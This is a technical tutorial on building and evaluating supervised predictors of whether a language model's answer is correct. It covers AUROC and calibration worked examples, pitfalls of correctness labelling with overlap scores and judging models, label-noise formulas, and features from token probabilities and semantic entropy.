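# Training and Testing a Supervised Predictor of Whether a Language Model's Answer Is Correct

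## What a reliability predictor does

A reliability predictor is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer needs some other sign of whether to rely on it. Builders train the predictor on answers that a person or a program has marked right or wrong. Researchers also call the predictor a calibrator or an uncertainty estimator. The language model that produces the answers is called the target model.

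To build one, a researcher puts questions with known answers to the target model and collects the replies. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one question can yield several different replies. A correctness function, which may be as simple as a string comparison with a reference answer, gives each reply a correctness label: 1 for right, 0 for wrong. A program then computes features, meaning numbers that describe the question, the reply or the target model's behaviour while producing it. The result is a table with one row per answer, as in this invented example:

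| Question | Answer | Average token probability | Share of ten samples that agree | Hedging words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Capital of Australia? | Probably Sydney | 0.52 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planet with the shortest day? | Saturn | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Planet with the shortest day? | I think Jupiter | 0.48 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 1869 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

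A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model writes. From many labeled rows, the classifier learns P(correct | features), the share of answers with similar features that are correct. After fitting, the predictor needs only the feature columns, so it can be used on new answers, which have no label.

A common choice of classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

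P(correct | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the list of features, and fitting finds the weights w and constant b whose predictions best match the labels. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) applies this formula to five signals from a model's chain of reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses 30 features per reasoning trace, five for each of six uncertainty measurements: the early, middle and late averages, the slope, and how well a straight line fits.

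*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task as finding a function g with g(x, y) ≈ E[s(y, y_true) | x, y], where x is now the prompt, y the response and s a quality score between 0 and 1. When s can only be 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability of a correct answer. The function never receives the true answer y_true, and its output should depend on the particular response y as well as on the question. Many practical predictors depend on the response less than their scores suggest.

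### What training adds

There are cheaper ways to get a confidence number. One is to read off the probability that the target model assigned to its own answer, with no labels and no fitting. This works tolerably for multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single token. In free-form text the probability spreads over many wordings of the same idea, and Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare the effect to adding a synonym of the right option to a multiple-choice test: each of the two then gets less probability than the idea deserves. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral 7B models on an open-ended version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Perplexity, a length-adjusted form of answer probability, generally did not predict correctness there. (Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning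 before measuring their spread, is another untrained score.)

The other method that takes little compute is to ask the model how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared self-ratings with answer probability on multiple-choice questions in four models running without extended reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The comparison used AUROC, a ranking measure for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across models and datasets, answer probability scored 0.62 to 0.80 and numerical self-ratings scored 0.51 to 0.68. The self-ratings did better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer or withdraw it.

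A trained predictor can take both numbers as features. It learns from labeled answers how much weight to give each and what probability of being right a given value corresponds to. This requires a set of graded answers, but not an enormous one. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned language models for this purpose and beat the simpler methods with about 1,000. Liu and colleagues call their supervised approach an upper bound on what any untrained score can achieve, which seems right for unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, but not for the samples people actually have. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* compares the fitted regression with each of its signals alone and keeps the single signal whenever that scores strictly better, so some of its final predictors are single signals.

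### Training, validation and test data

A classifier can do much better on the answers it was trained on than on new ones, so researchers divide the labelled answers into three parts. They use the training data to fit the predictor's weights and the validation data to choose between versions of it, for example with more or fewer features. They use the test data only after making all such choices, to compute the score they report. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) used 3,200 labelled answers for training, 800 for validation and 8,000 for testing. If a question has several answers in the data, all of them should go in the same part (a question-level split).

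### Two measures, by hand

Suppose a fitted predictor gives these scores to the five answers above: Canberra 0.9, 1869 0.6 and Jupiter 0.3, all correct; Saturn 0.6 and Sydney 0.1, both wrong. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The usual way to estimate it, as *powerROC* (2025) sets out, is to go through every pair:

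| | Saturn (0.6) | Sydney (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (0.9) | 1 | 1 |
| 1869 (0.6) | ½ | 1 |
| Jupiter (0.3) | 0 | 1 |

The six cells add up to 4.5, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

This is a pooled AUROC, because it compares answers across all the questions together. Only two of the six pairs set answers to the same question against each other: Canberra beats Sydney, and Jupiter loses to Saturn. The within-question AUROC is therefore 0.5, no better than a coin. The four pairs that cross questions score 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

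pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

where λ is the fraction of pairs that share a question, here one third.

A predictor is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so about 70% of the answers that score about 0.7 should be correct. One can check this by grouping answers by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its answers that are correct. The three answers scoring above 0.5 average 0.7, and two of them are correct (0.67), a gap of 0.03. The two lower ones average 0.2, and one of them is correct (0.5), a gap of 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, or 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.14. Five answers are far too few for a real estimate.

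AUROC and calibration error need to be reported separately because calibration error can change while AUROC stays the same. Halving all five scores preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but the calibration error, computed with the same two groups, rises to 0.35.

### A running example and three uses

Suppose we sample ten answers from a target model to each of 1,000 questions, for 10,000 answers in all. The model answers half of the questions, the easy ones, correctly 90% of the time and the other half, the hard ones, correctly 10% of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, assume these proportions hold exactly, so each easy question gets nine correct answers and each hard question gets one.

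A predictor could score answers only by whether the question is easy or hard, assigning 0.9 to every answer in the easy half and 0.1 to every answer in the hard half. It would be perfectly calibrated. The 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers form 25 million pairs. In 20.25 million of them, the correct answer comes from an easy question and the incorrect one from a hard question, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks 0.25 million pairs incorrectly, and the other 4.5 million are ties, which count half. The pooled AUROC is therefore high, at (20.25 + 2.25) / 25 = 0.90, but the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5 because all ten answers to a question receive the same score.

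Whether this predictor is good depends on its use. An operator can use it to withhold doubtful answers by setting a threshold and showing only answers that score above it. The share of questions that still get an answer is called the coverage. With a threshold of 0.5 and one answer per question, the operator shows half of the answers, and 90% of those are right, compared with 50% without the filter. The predictor can legitimately achieve this by recognising hard questions. If the operator decides what share of answers to withhold, the predictor only needs to rank them well. If the operator instead wants to show every answer that is at least 80% likely to be right, the predictor's probabilities must also be calibrated.

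This predictor does not help choose the best of several answers to one question. All ten candidates get the same score, so the choice between them is random and is right half the time, as it was without a predictor. A predictor that ranked each question's answers perfectly would be right every time, because every question here has at least one correct answer among its ten. Pooled AUROC barely reflects this difference. Only 9,000 of the 25 million pairs share a question, so going from chance to perfect ranking on those pairs, with all other comparisons unchanged, would raise pooled AUROC by less than 0.0002.

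The third use is as evidence for a claim about the target model, usually that it "knows what it knows". To support that claim, a predictor must clearly beat a question-only baseline, which is a classifier that reads only the questions. Suppose the predictor above, with its AUROC of 0.90, had taken its features from the target model's internal activity. If the wording of the questions reveals which ones are hard, the baseline would reach 0.90 as well, and the predictor's score would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Claims about a single attempt also require comparisons between answers to the same question. As Bulut points out, a dataset with one answer per question contains no same-question pairs (λ = 0), so a pooled AUROC on it, however high, cannot by itself show that the features carry information about the attempt.

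### Origins

Researchers had trained classifiers to predict another model's errors well before the current language models. Kamath and colleagues applied the method to question answering on unfamiliar material. They used BERT-base, a small language model by present standards, trained to pick answers out of Wikipedia passages in the SQuAD dataset. Their calibrator was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. On mixtures of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, it let the system answer 56.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy, against 48.2% using the top answer probability alone. Without passage length the figure fell to 51.7%, and they note that passage length differs greatly between datasets, so part of the gain may come from identifying a question's source dataset. Later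 that year Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, trained a calibrator on the internal states of BlenderBot 2.7B, a chatbot that got about 5% of trivia questions right. Its ECE was 0.018, but a constant guess of 5% would also score close to zero. Better evidence is that the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9% when the calibrator's output determined how confident the chatbot sounded. A version of the calibrator that used only the question did almost as well.

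In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied whether Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own knowledge. Besides asking a model whether its own proposed answer was true, they trained models to predict, before producing any answer, the probability "P(IK)" that they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question; if 20 were correct, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 with the opposite label. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but the same predictor scored only 0.624 on grade-school mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for anyone, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training texts on the questions that only one of the two answered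 correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right; for the second model the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. These differences of about six percentage points show that P(IK) carried some model-specific signal. Kapoor and colleagues later found, in contrast, that Mistral 7B, after training, predicted the correctness of Llama-2 7B's answers better than Llama-2 7B itself did.

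## Labelling answers as correct or incorrect

A reliability predictor learns about correctness only from its labels, and its test score also depends on labels, so mistakes in the correctness function, the procedure that produces them, affect both training and testing. Such mistakes are unlikely when a program can run generated code against tests or compare a final number with the solution. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every uncertainty method should succeed on such tasks before anyone applies it to open-ended text. But most evaluations use question answering, including 11 of the 14 earlier ones that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) list in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. In question answering, the correctness function usually has to decide whether a free-form answer means the same as a short reference answer.

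### Comparing words

Exact match marks an answer correct only if it equals the reference, usually after a program has converted capitals to lowercase and removed punctuation. This strict test takes little compute. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with native speakers' marks on riddles in dozens of languages, where each riddle has a short reference answer. Exact match rejected many valid answers and ranked the 28 model configurations they tested differently than the speakers' marks did.

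A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference or one of its listed aliases. Mielke and colleagues compared this rule with human marks on their chatbot's trivia answers. People agreed with 85% of the rule's "correct" labels, and the rule accepted 91% of the answers that people had marked correct.

Overlap scores give partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the answer gives precision. The usual version, F1, combines the two:

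F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a label. Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, the reference is "9 November 1989", and a target model gives these invented answers:

| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall | Careful human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1989 | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | correct |
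| The Berlin Wall fell on the night of 9 November 1989, after a mistaken announcement at a press conference. | wrong | 0.27 | 1.00 | correct |
| 10 November 1989 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 | wrong |
| Either 9 November 1989 or 10 November 1989 | wrong | 0.55 | 1.00 | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.5, F1 marks the correct full-sentence answer as incorrect and the wrong date as correct. Recall with a threshold of 1 gets both right but marks the answer that names two dates as correct.

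The problem with F1 is clearest when the reference is a single word, because the threshold then only limits the length of correct answers. An answer of n words that contains the reference scores 2/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.5 accepts at most three words and a threshold of 0.3 at most five. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of two related scores, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, return zero if either text is shorter than two or four words respectively, so a one-word answer is labelled incorrect even when it is identical to the reference.

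### Comparing meanings

Embedding methods represent the meaning of each text as lists of numbers and measure how similar those lists are. SentenceBERT compares one list for the whole answer with one for the reference, while BERTScore matches the texts token by token. Both can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, but the scores still need a threshold to become labels, and two dates one day apart may well score as similar.

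A judging model is a language model that labels a proposed answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. With the usual prompt, it decides whether the proposed answer means the same as the reference. This suits questions with one answer but fails on tasks such as writing a sentence under given constraints, where the reference is only one of many valid solutions. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judging models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families on COLLIE, a dataset of such tasks whose solutions a program can check exactly. Only the largest models, with a prompt that presented the reference as an example, ranked uncertainty methods in an order at all similar to the order given by the exact check.

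### Human marking and cases that need a rule

Researchers check the other methods against human marks, but human markers need rules too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) instructed markers to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the proposed answer was equivalent to the reference. This makes marking more consistent, but errors in the reference carry over into the labels.

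TriviaQA, which many of these studies use, contains faulty questions and answer keys. One question asks what tool is used to sharpen a knife, and its key lists "steel" with aliases such as "Steel in Africa". When Mielke and colleagues' chatbot answered "whetstone", two of three markers called it wrong and one called it correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. A question about the actor Donald Sutherland accepts "Sutherlandshire", and a question about types of wild cat has the key "(Wild) at". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". Checking where judges disagree is therefore an easy way to find questions to repair or drop. If faulty keys are more common in some topics than in others, a predictor can also predict the labels better by recognising the topic.

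Partly correct answers can be common. Mielke and colleagues' markers used four categories, one of them for answers that were correct but added something false. About a third of the answers counted as correct were in this category, and counting them as incorrect would have cut the chatbot's accuracy on the validation questions from 5.7% to 3.8%. Santilli and colleagues' marking guidelines allow extra detail unless it introduces a contradiction. For long answers, Chen and colleagues recommend splitting the text into single factual claims and checking each against outside sources. Each claim then gets its own label, so nobody has to decide how many errors make a whole answer wrong.

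The judging prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has explicit rules for two other cases. An answer that offers several candidates, such as "X or Y", counts as incorrect unless every candidate is correct, and refusals get their own label. Counting refusals as incorrect can raise the predictor's AUROC, because they are easy to recognise from phrases such as "I don't know". Suppose 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are refusals, and the predictor ranks all of them below every correct answer. If its AUROC on attempted answers is 0.65, its overall AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.755. It seems best to report the AUROC on attempted answers alongside the number of refusals.

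### Changing only the labeller

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of correctness function matters by changing only that function. They used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, which supply no supporting text, and from SQuAD, which supplies a passage. They instructed the target models, Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B, to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence".

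They labelled the answers with seven correctness functions: ROUGE-L (F1 and recall versions), ROUGE-1, the word-overlap F1 of SQuAD, BERTScore, SentenceBERT, AlignScore (a small model trained to check factual consistency) and Qwen2.5-72B prompted as a judge. They then computed the AUROC of eight uncertainty methods against each set of labels. The methods included answer probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes, which are logistic regressions on the target model's internal state. Both the AUROC values and the ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function.

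To find out which labels to trust, four people marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). AlignScore and the prompted judge agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, and the ranking of uncertainty methods was fairly stable under these three. Several overlap and embedding scores agreed poorly with people, some no better than chance when the threshold was badly chosen. The best threshold varied with the dataset and the wordiness of the answers, so a value from an earlier paper may not transfer.

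The study included two baselines that counted the tokens or characters in the answer. These were competitive with the uncertainty methods under overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under the two judges' labels. This is strong evidence that part of the measured performance came from answer length. The evidence for using judges is slightly weaker than the evidence against ROUGE-L F1, because all the human-marked answers came from one small model and the prompted judge belongs to the same model family.

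### How a shared bias changes the ranking

The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. ROUGE-L F1 also falls as a correct answer gets longer. Long correct answers therefore tend to get both a high uncertainty score and an "incorrect" label, and the uncertainty score gets credit for detecting errors that the target model never made. Perplexity averages over tokens and gets less of this credit, so it ranks lower even if it is equally good at detecting false answers.

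An extreme hypothetical case shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 answers, half are correct. Half are short and half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The labeller marks every short answer accurately but marks every long answer as incorrect.

| Score | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with these labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shorter ranked higher | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A useful signal unrelated to length | 0.75 | 0.67 |
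| A predictor trained on these labels, using both | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The labeller marks 250 answers correct, all of them short, and 750 wrong, of which 500 are long. Ranking by length puts every answer marked correct above the long ones and ties it with the short ones marked wrong, so length scores 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83. Of the 750 answers marked wrong, 500 really are wrong and 250 are correct but mislabelled. The useful signal can't separate the mislabelled answers from those marked correct, so it scores 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.67. Length now scores higher than the useful signal, reversing their original order.

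The third row matters most for supervised predictors. Fitting estimates the probability that the *labeller* marks an answer correct, and for every long answer that probability is 0. With enough data, the predictor therefore learns to rank all long answers last and uses the useful signal only among the short ones. It scores 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.92 when tested with the faulty labels, but only 0.56 with the true labels. This is below the 0.75 of the useful signal alone because the predictor ranks long correct answers below short wrong ones. Fitting gives weight to any feature that predicts the labeller's mistakes, whereas an untrained score benefits from those mistakes only if its formula happens to depend on the property that causes them. Testing on new questions does not reveal the problem if the same labeller marks the answers.

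Real labellers are less extreme, but they still inflate measured performance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that overlap labels systematically overstate how well methods detect false answers. Performance dropped steeply for all the tested methods when the overlap score was replaced with a judge validated against human judgements. The study also found that simple signals such as answer length could match complex detectors.

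Length is the clearest property that can affect both the labels and the confidence scores, but there may be others. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words may both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference answer. They also suggest that writing style might affect both a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence. Such bias can make a method's AUROC too low as well as too high. It will be too low if the labeller tends to accept the answers about which the method is least confident.

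Researchers can also favour their own method, deliberately or not, through their choice of labeller. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed this on models including Llama-3 8B and 70B, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 32B. With labels averaged over several judges, perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of their question-answering comparisons, and answer length in 31%. When they picked the most favourable correctness function for each method, those shares rose to 44% and 56%.

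### Random label errors

Not all errors line up with the score. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and each label is flipped at random with probability p. Draw one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, and let A be the true AUROC. With A = 0.80 and p = 0.1, the possible cases are:

| Labels of the pair | Probability | Chance that the answer labelled correct scores higher | Product |
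|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − p)² = 0.81 | A = 0.80 | 0.648 |
| One right, one flipped | 2p(1 − p) = 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Both flipped | p² = 0.01 | 1 − A = 0.20 | 0.002 |

If exactly one label is flipped, the two answers are really both correct or both incorrect, so each is equally likely to score higher. The products add up to 0.74. In general,

measured AUROC = (1 − p)²A + p(1 − p) + p²(1 − A) = (1 − 2p)A + p

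and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2p)(A − 0.5)

Random errors therefore shrink the AUROC's distance from chance by a fixed proportion. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same result differently, showing that e random errors among N balanced labels shift the AUROC by about (e/N) × |2A − 1|, which is again 0.06 in this example.

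Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the formula and conclude that random label errors bias the AUROC. Santilli and colleagues also say that random errors may move scores towards 0.5, and their appendix derives this shrinkage. They still call the AUROC "noisy but unbiased" under random errors, by which they mean that the errors favour no method over another. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data the methods keep their order as long as the labels are better than chance. The AUROC values are still too low, and more data with the same error rate will not correct them.

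The shrinkage can be much larger when the classes are unbalanced or errors are more common in one direction. The appendix of Santilli and colleagues covers this case, and its formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

where a is the share of "correct" labels that are right and b the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. (The appendix calls these the true positive and true negative rates, terms that normally mean something else.) In Mielke and colleagues' data, alias matching disagreed with people on only 1.4% of answers. But correct answers were so rare that 15% of the "correct" labels were wrong, and the distance from chance would shrink by about 16%, compared with 3% for the same error rate in balanced data. A labeller that marked everything wrong would have agreed with people 94% of the time, so raw agreement says little here.

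Random labelling errors also affect what a predictor learns. If every label has a 10% chance of being flipped, a certainly correct answer has a 90% chance of being labelled correct, so a well-fitted predictor gives it 0.9. With enough data, the errors don't change how the predictor ranks answers, but they push its probabilities too close to 0.5. If the test labels are flipped at the same rate, those probabilities will still look calibrated.

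*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* stresses that a few labelling errors can do more harm than the average suggests, depending on which answers are mislabelled. In a balanced set of N answers with an AUROC of 0.80, flipping a random label lowers the AUROC by about 0.6/N on average. Flipping the label of the highest-scoring correct answer lowers it by about 2/N, more than three times as much.

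### How often judges are wrong

Recent checks of judges against people found quite different error rates. In *Why Don't You Know?*, a human marker agreed with the judge on 98% of single-answer factual questions, and on 99.3% and 100% of two other question types. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, the judge, Qwen3-32B, was 92.7% accurate on 300 answers from GPT-5.2.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) breaks down the errors of a judge that marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with people in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% it rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was accurate but less specific than the reference, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. As a result, 28% of its "incorrect" labels were wrong. By the formula above, errors at these rates would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to a measured 0.71, even if they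 were unrelated to the predictor's scores. They may well be related, since a model may give vaguer answers when it is uncertain about the details.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) finds that judges' errors lower the measured performance of better uncertainty scores more than that of worse ones. Random errors alone would cause some of this effect. If each label has a probability p = 0.1 of being flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 falls by 0.08 and one of 0.60 falls by only 0.02, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24.

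Judges also disagree with one another, and with themselves when their output is sampled randomly. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Computing the AUROC separately under about four varied judges and averaging the results halved this standard deviation, and more than about ten judge calls brought little further benefit. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40. However, averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share.

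### A procedure for labelling

1. **Choose the labeller before looking at any predictor's score.** Use an exact check where the task allows one, such as unit tests for code. For free-form answers, a judging model with the reference answer in its prompt is the best default on present evidence. Write down the rules for refusals, several candidate answers, missing detail and false additions, and give the same rules to the judge and to the human markers.

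2. **Have people mark a random sample.** *AMA-Bench* is a reasonable model: at least two people marked each of its 300 answers, and a third settled disagreements where necessary. A sample of that size fixes an agreement rate near 93% to within about three percentage points. The markers should not see the judge's verdict or the predictor's score. The sample should come from the same target model and questions as the predictor's data, because a judge that works well on trivia may not work well on law.

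3. **Report both kinds of error, and report agreement separately for short and long answers.** Agreement of 97% on short answers and 85% on long ones averages to a respectable 91% if the groups are equally large, but a predictor can exploit the difference. The same comparison between answers that the predictor scores high and low is an even more direct test of whether the labeller's errors line up with its scores.

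4. **Do not use one model as both the judge and a source of features.** Suppose a feature is the model's own estimate that an answer is true. If the same model then acts as judge, a misunderstanding that raises the estimate can also produce a false "correct" label, and the predictor's score rises for no good reason. Santilli and colleagues warn about this, although they expect the effect to be limited because such judging errors are fairly rare. A judge from a different model family reduces the risk, but two models can still make the same mistake.

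5. **Compute the final score on human labels as well, if there are enough of them.** A predictor that loses much of its AUROC when human labels replace the judge's has probably learned some of the judge's habits. If human labels are too few, a second correctness function of a different kind is a weaker substitute. It is also possible to build the judge's error rates into the estimate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does when evaluating language models. For AUROC, one can divide the measured distance from 0.5 by (a + b − 1), but this correction is valid only if the errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores. In the invented example with long answers, a + b − 1 is 2/3, and the correction would raise the trained predictor's 0.92 to an impossible 1.13.

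## Features from token probabilities and repeated answers

Once the answers have labels, the next step is to compute their features. This section covers features from token probabilities, which measure how much probability the target model assigned to the words it wrote, and from repeated sampling, which measures how often the model gives the same answer again.

### From a single answer

At each position in an answer, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question x and the text so far, and then draws one token. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens soon gives a tiny number, so programs add logarithms instead. For an answer s with N tokens, the sequence log-probability is

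log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

and the length-normalised log-probability is the same sum divided by N. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is one divided by that mean. The lowest token probability, minᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x), ignores everything except the least likely token in the answer.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the longest river in Europe. For simplicity, assume that each word is one token, and that the model gives "Volga" a probability of 0.5 and every other word it writes a probability of 0.95.

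| Answer | Sequence log-probability | Length-normalised | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Volga | −0.74 | −0.37 | 0.5 |
| The longest river in Europe is the Volga | −1.05 | −0.13 | 0.5 |

Both answers make the same claim with the same doubt about the name. The sequence log-probability ranks the short answer higher, as it usually does, while the length-normalised form ranks the long answer higher because its near-certain words raise the average. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) interprets length normalisation as an assumption that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true. The lowest token probability is the same for both answers here, but in a long answer the least likely token may only reflect a choice between two phrasings.

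Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared the lowest token probability with the length-normalised probability on Gemini 1.0 Pro, using 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. The lowest token probability gave the better F1 score on the four benchmarks of trivia, science and common-sense questions, while the length-normalised probability was better on the two benchmarks of mathematical word problems. Both are calculated from the same token probabilities, so it makes sense to compute both.

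Token entropy also uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. At position i it is

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ P(v | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x) log P(v | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The mean token entropy is the average of Hᵢ over the answer, and the maximum token entropy is its largest value. If the model gives "Volga" 0.5, "Danube" 0.4 and "Rhine" 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.94 nats. If it gives "Volga" 0.5 and fifty other names 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, although the probability of "Volga" has not changed.

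The entropy at a position depends on the text before it, not on the token the model draws there. As answers to the same question, "The Volga" and "The Danube" therefore have identical token entropies but different probabilities. For very short answers, token entropy depends almost entirely on the question.

### From repeated answers

The entropy of complete answers has the same problem with wording as answer probability. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 nats if the two Paris answers count as one. The lower value better reflects how little doubt there is. It is called the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over meanings.

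To estimate semantic entropy, a program samples K answers to the same prompt, with a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) above zero, and groups answers with the same meaning into clusters. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. They tested for this with DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, it was 92.7% accurate for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a dataset of questions about supplied passages.

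Finally, the program adds up the probabilities in each cluster c and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) = Σ P(s | x) over the answers s in c

The semantic entropy calculation rescales the cluster probabilities p(c) so that they add up to 1. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster, p(c) = n(c)/K, can replace them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that this count-based version performed about as well. They tested Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question-answering datasets, with ten samples per question. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

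The same clusters yield an agreement share. For an answer y it is

agreement share = (number of samples with the same meaning as y) / K

Another option is to score the similarity of each pair of answers between 0 and 1 and take the average. The average over all pairs describes the question, and the average over the pairs that include y describes the answer y.

### A worked example

Suppose ten samples for the river question contain six answers meaning the Volga, three meaning the Danube and one meaning the Rhine. The agreement share is 0.6 for a Volga answer, 0.3 for a Danube answer and 0.1 for the Rhine. There are three clusters, and the count-based semantic entropy is

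−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

If similarity is 1 for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, then 18 of the 45 pairs (15 Volga and 3 Danube) have similarity 1, so the mean pairwise similarity is 18/45 = 0.40.

The agreement share of 0.6 includes the answer itself as one of the ten samples. Comparing a Volga answer with only the other nine gives 5/9, or about 0.56. Either convention works if the builder uses it for both training and new answers.

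Clustering mistakes can change these values considerably:

| Clustering | Cluster sizes | Agreement share, Volga | Agreement share, Danube | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Volga answers split | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.4 or 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.28 |
| Volga and Danube merged | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

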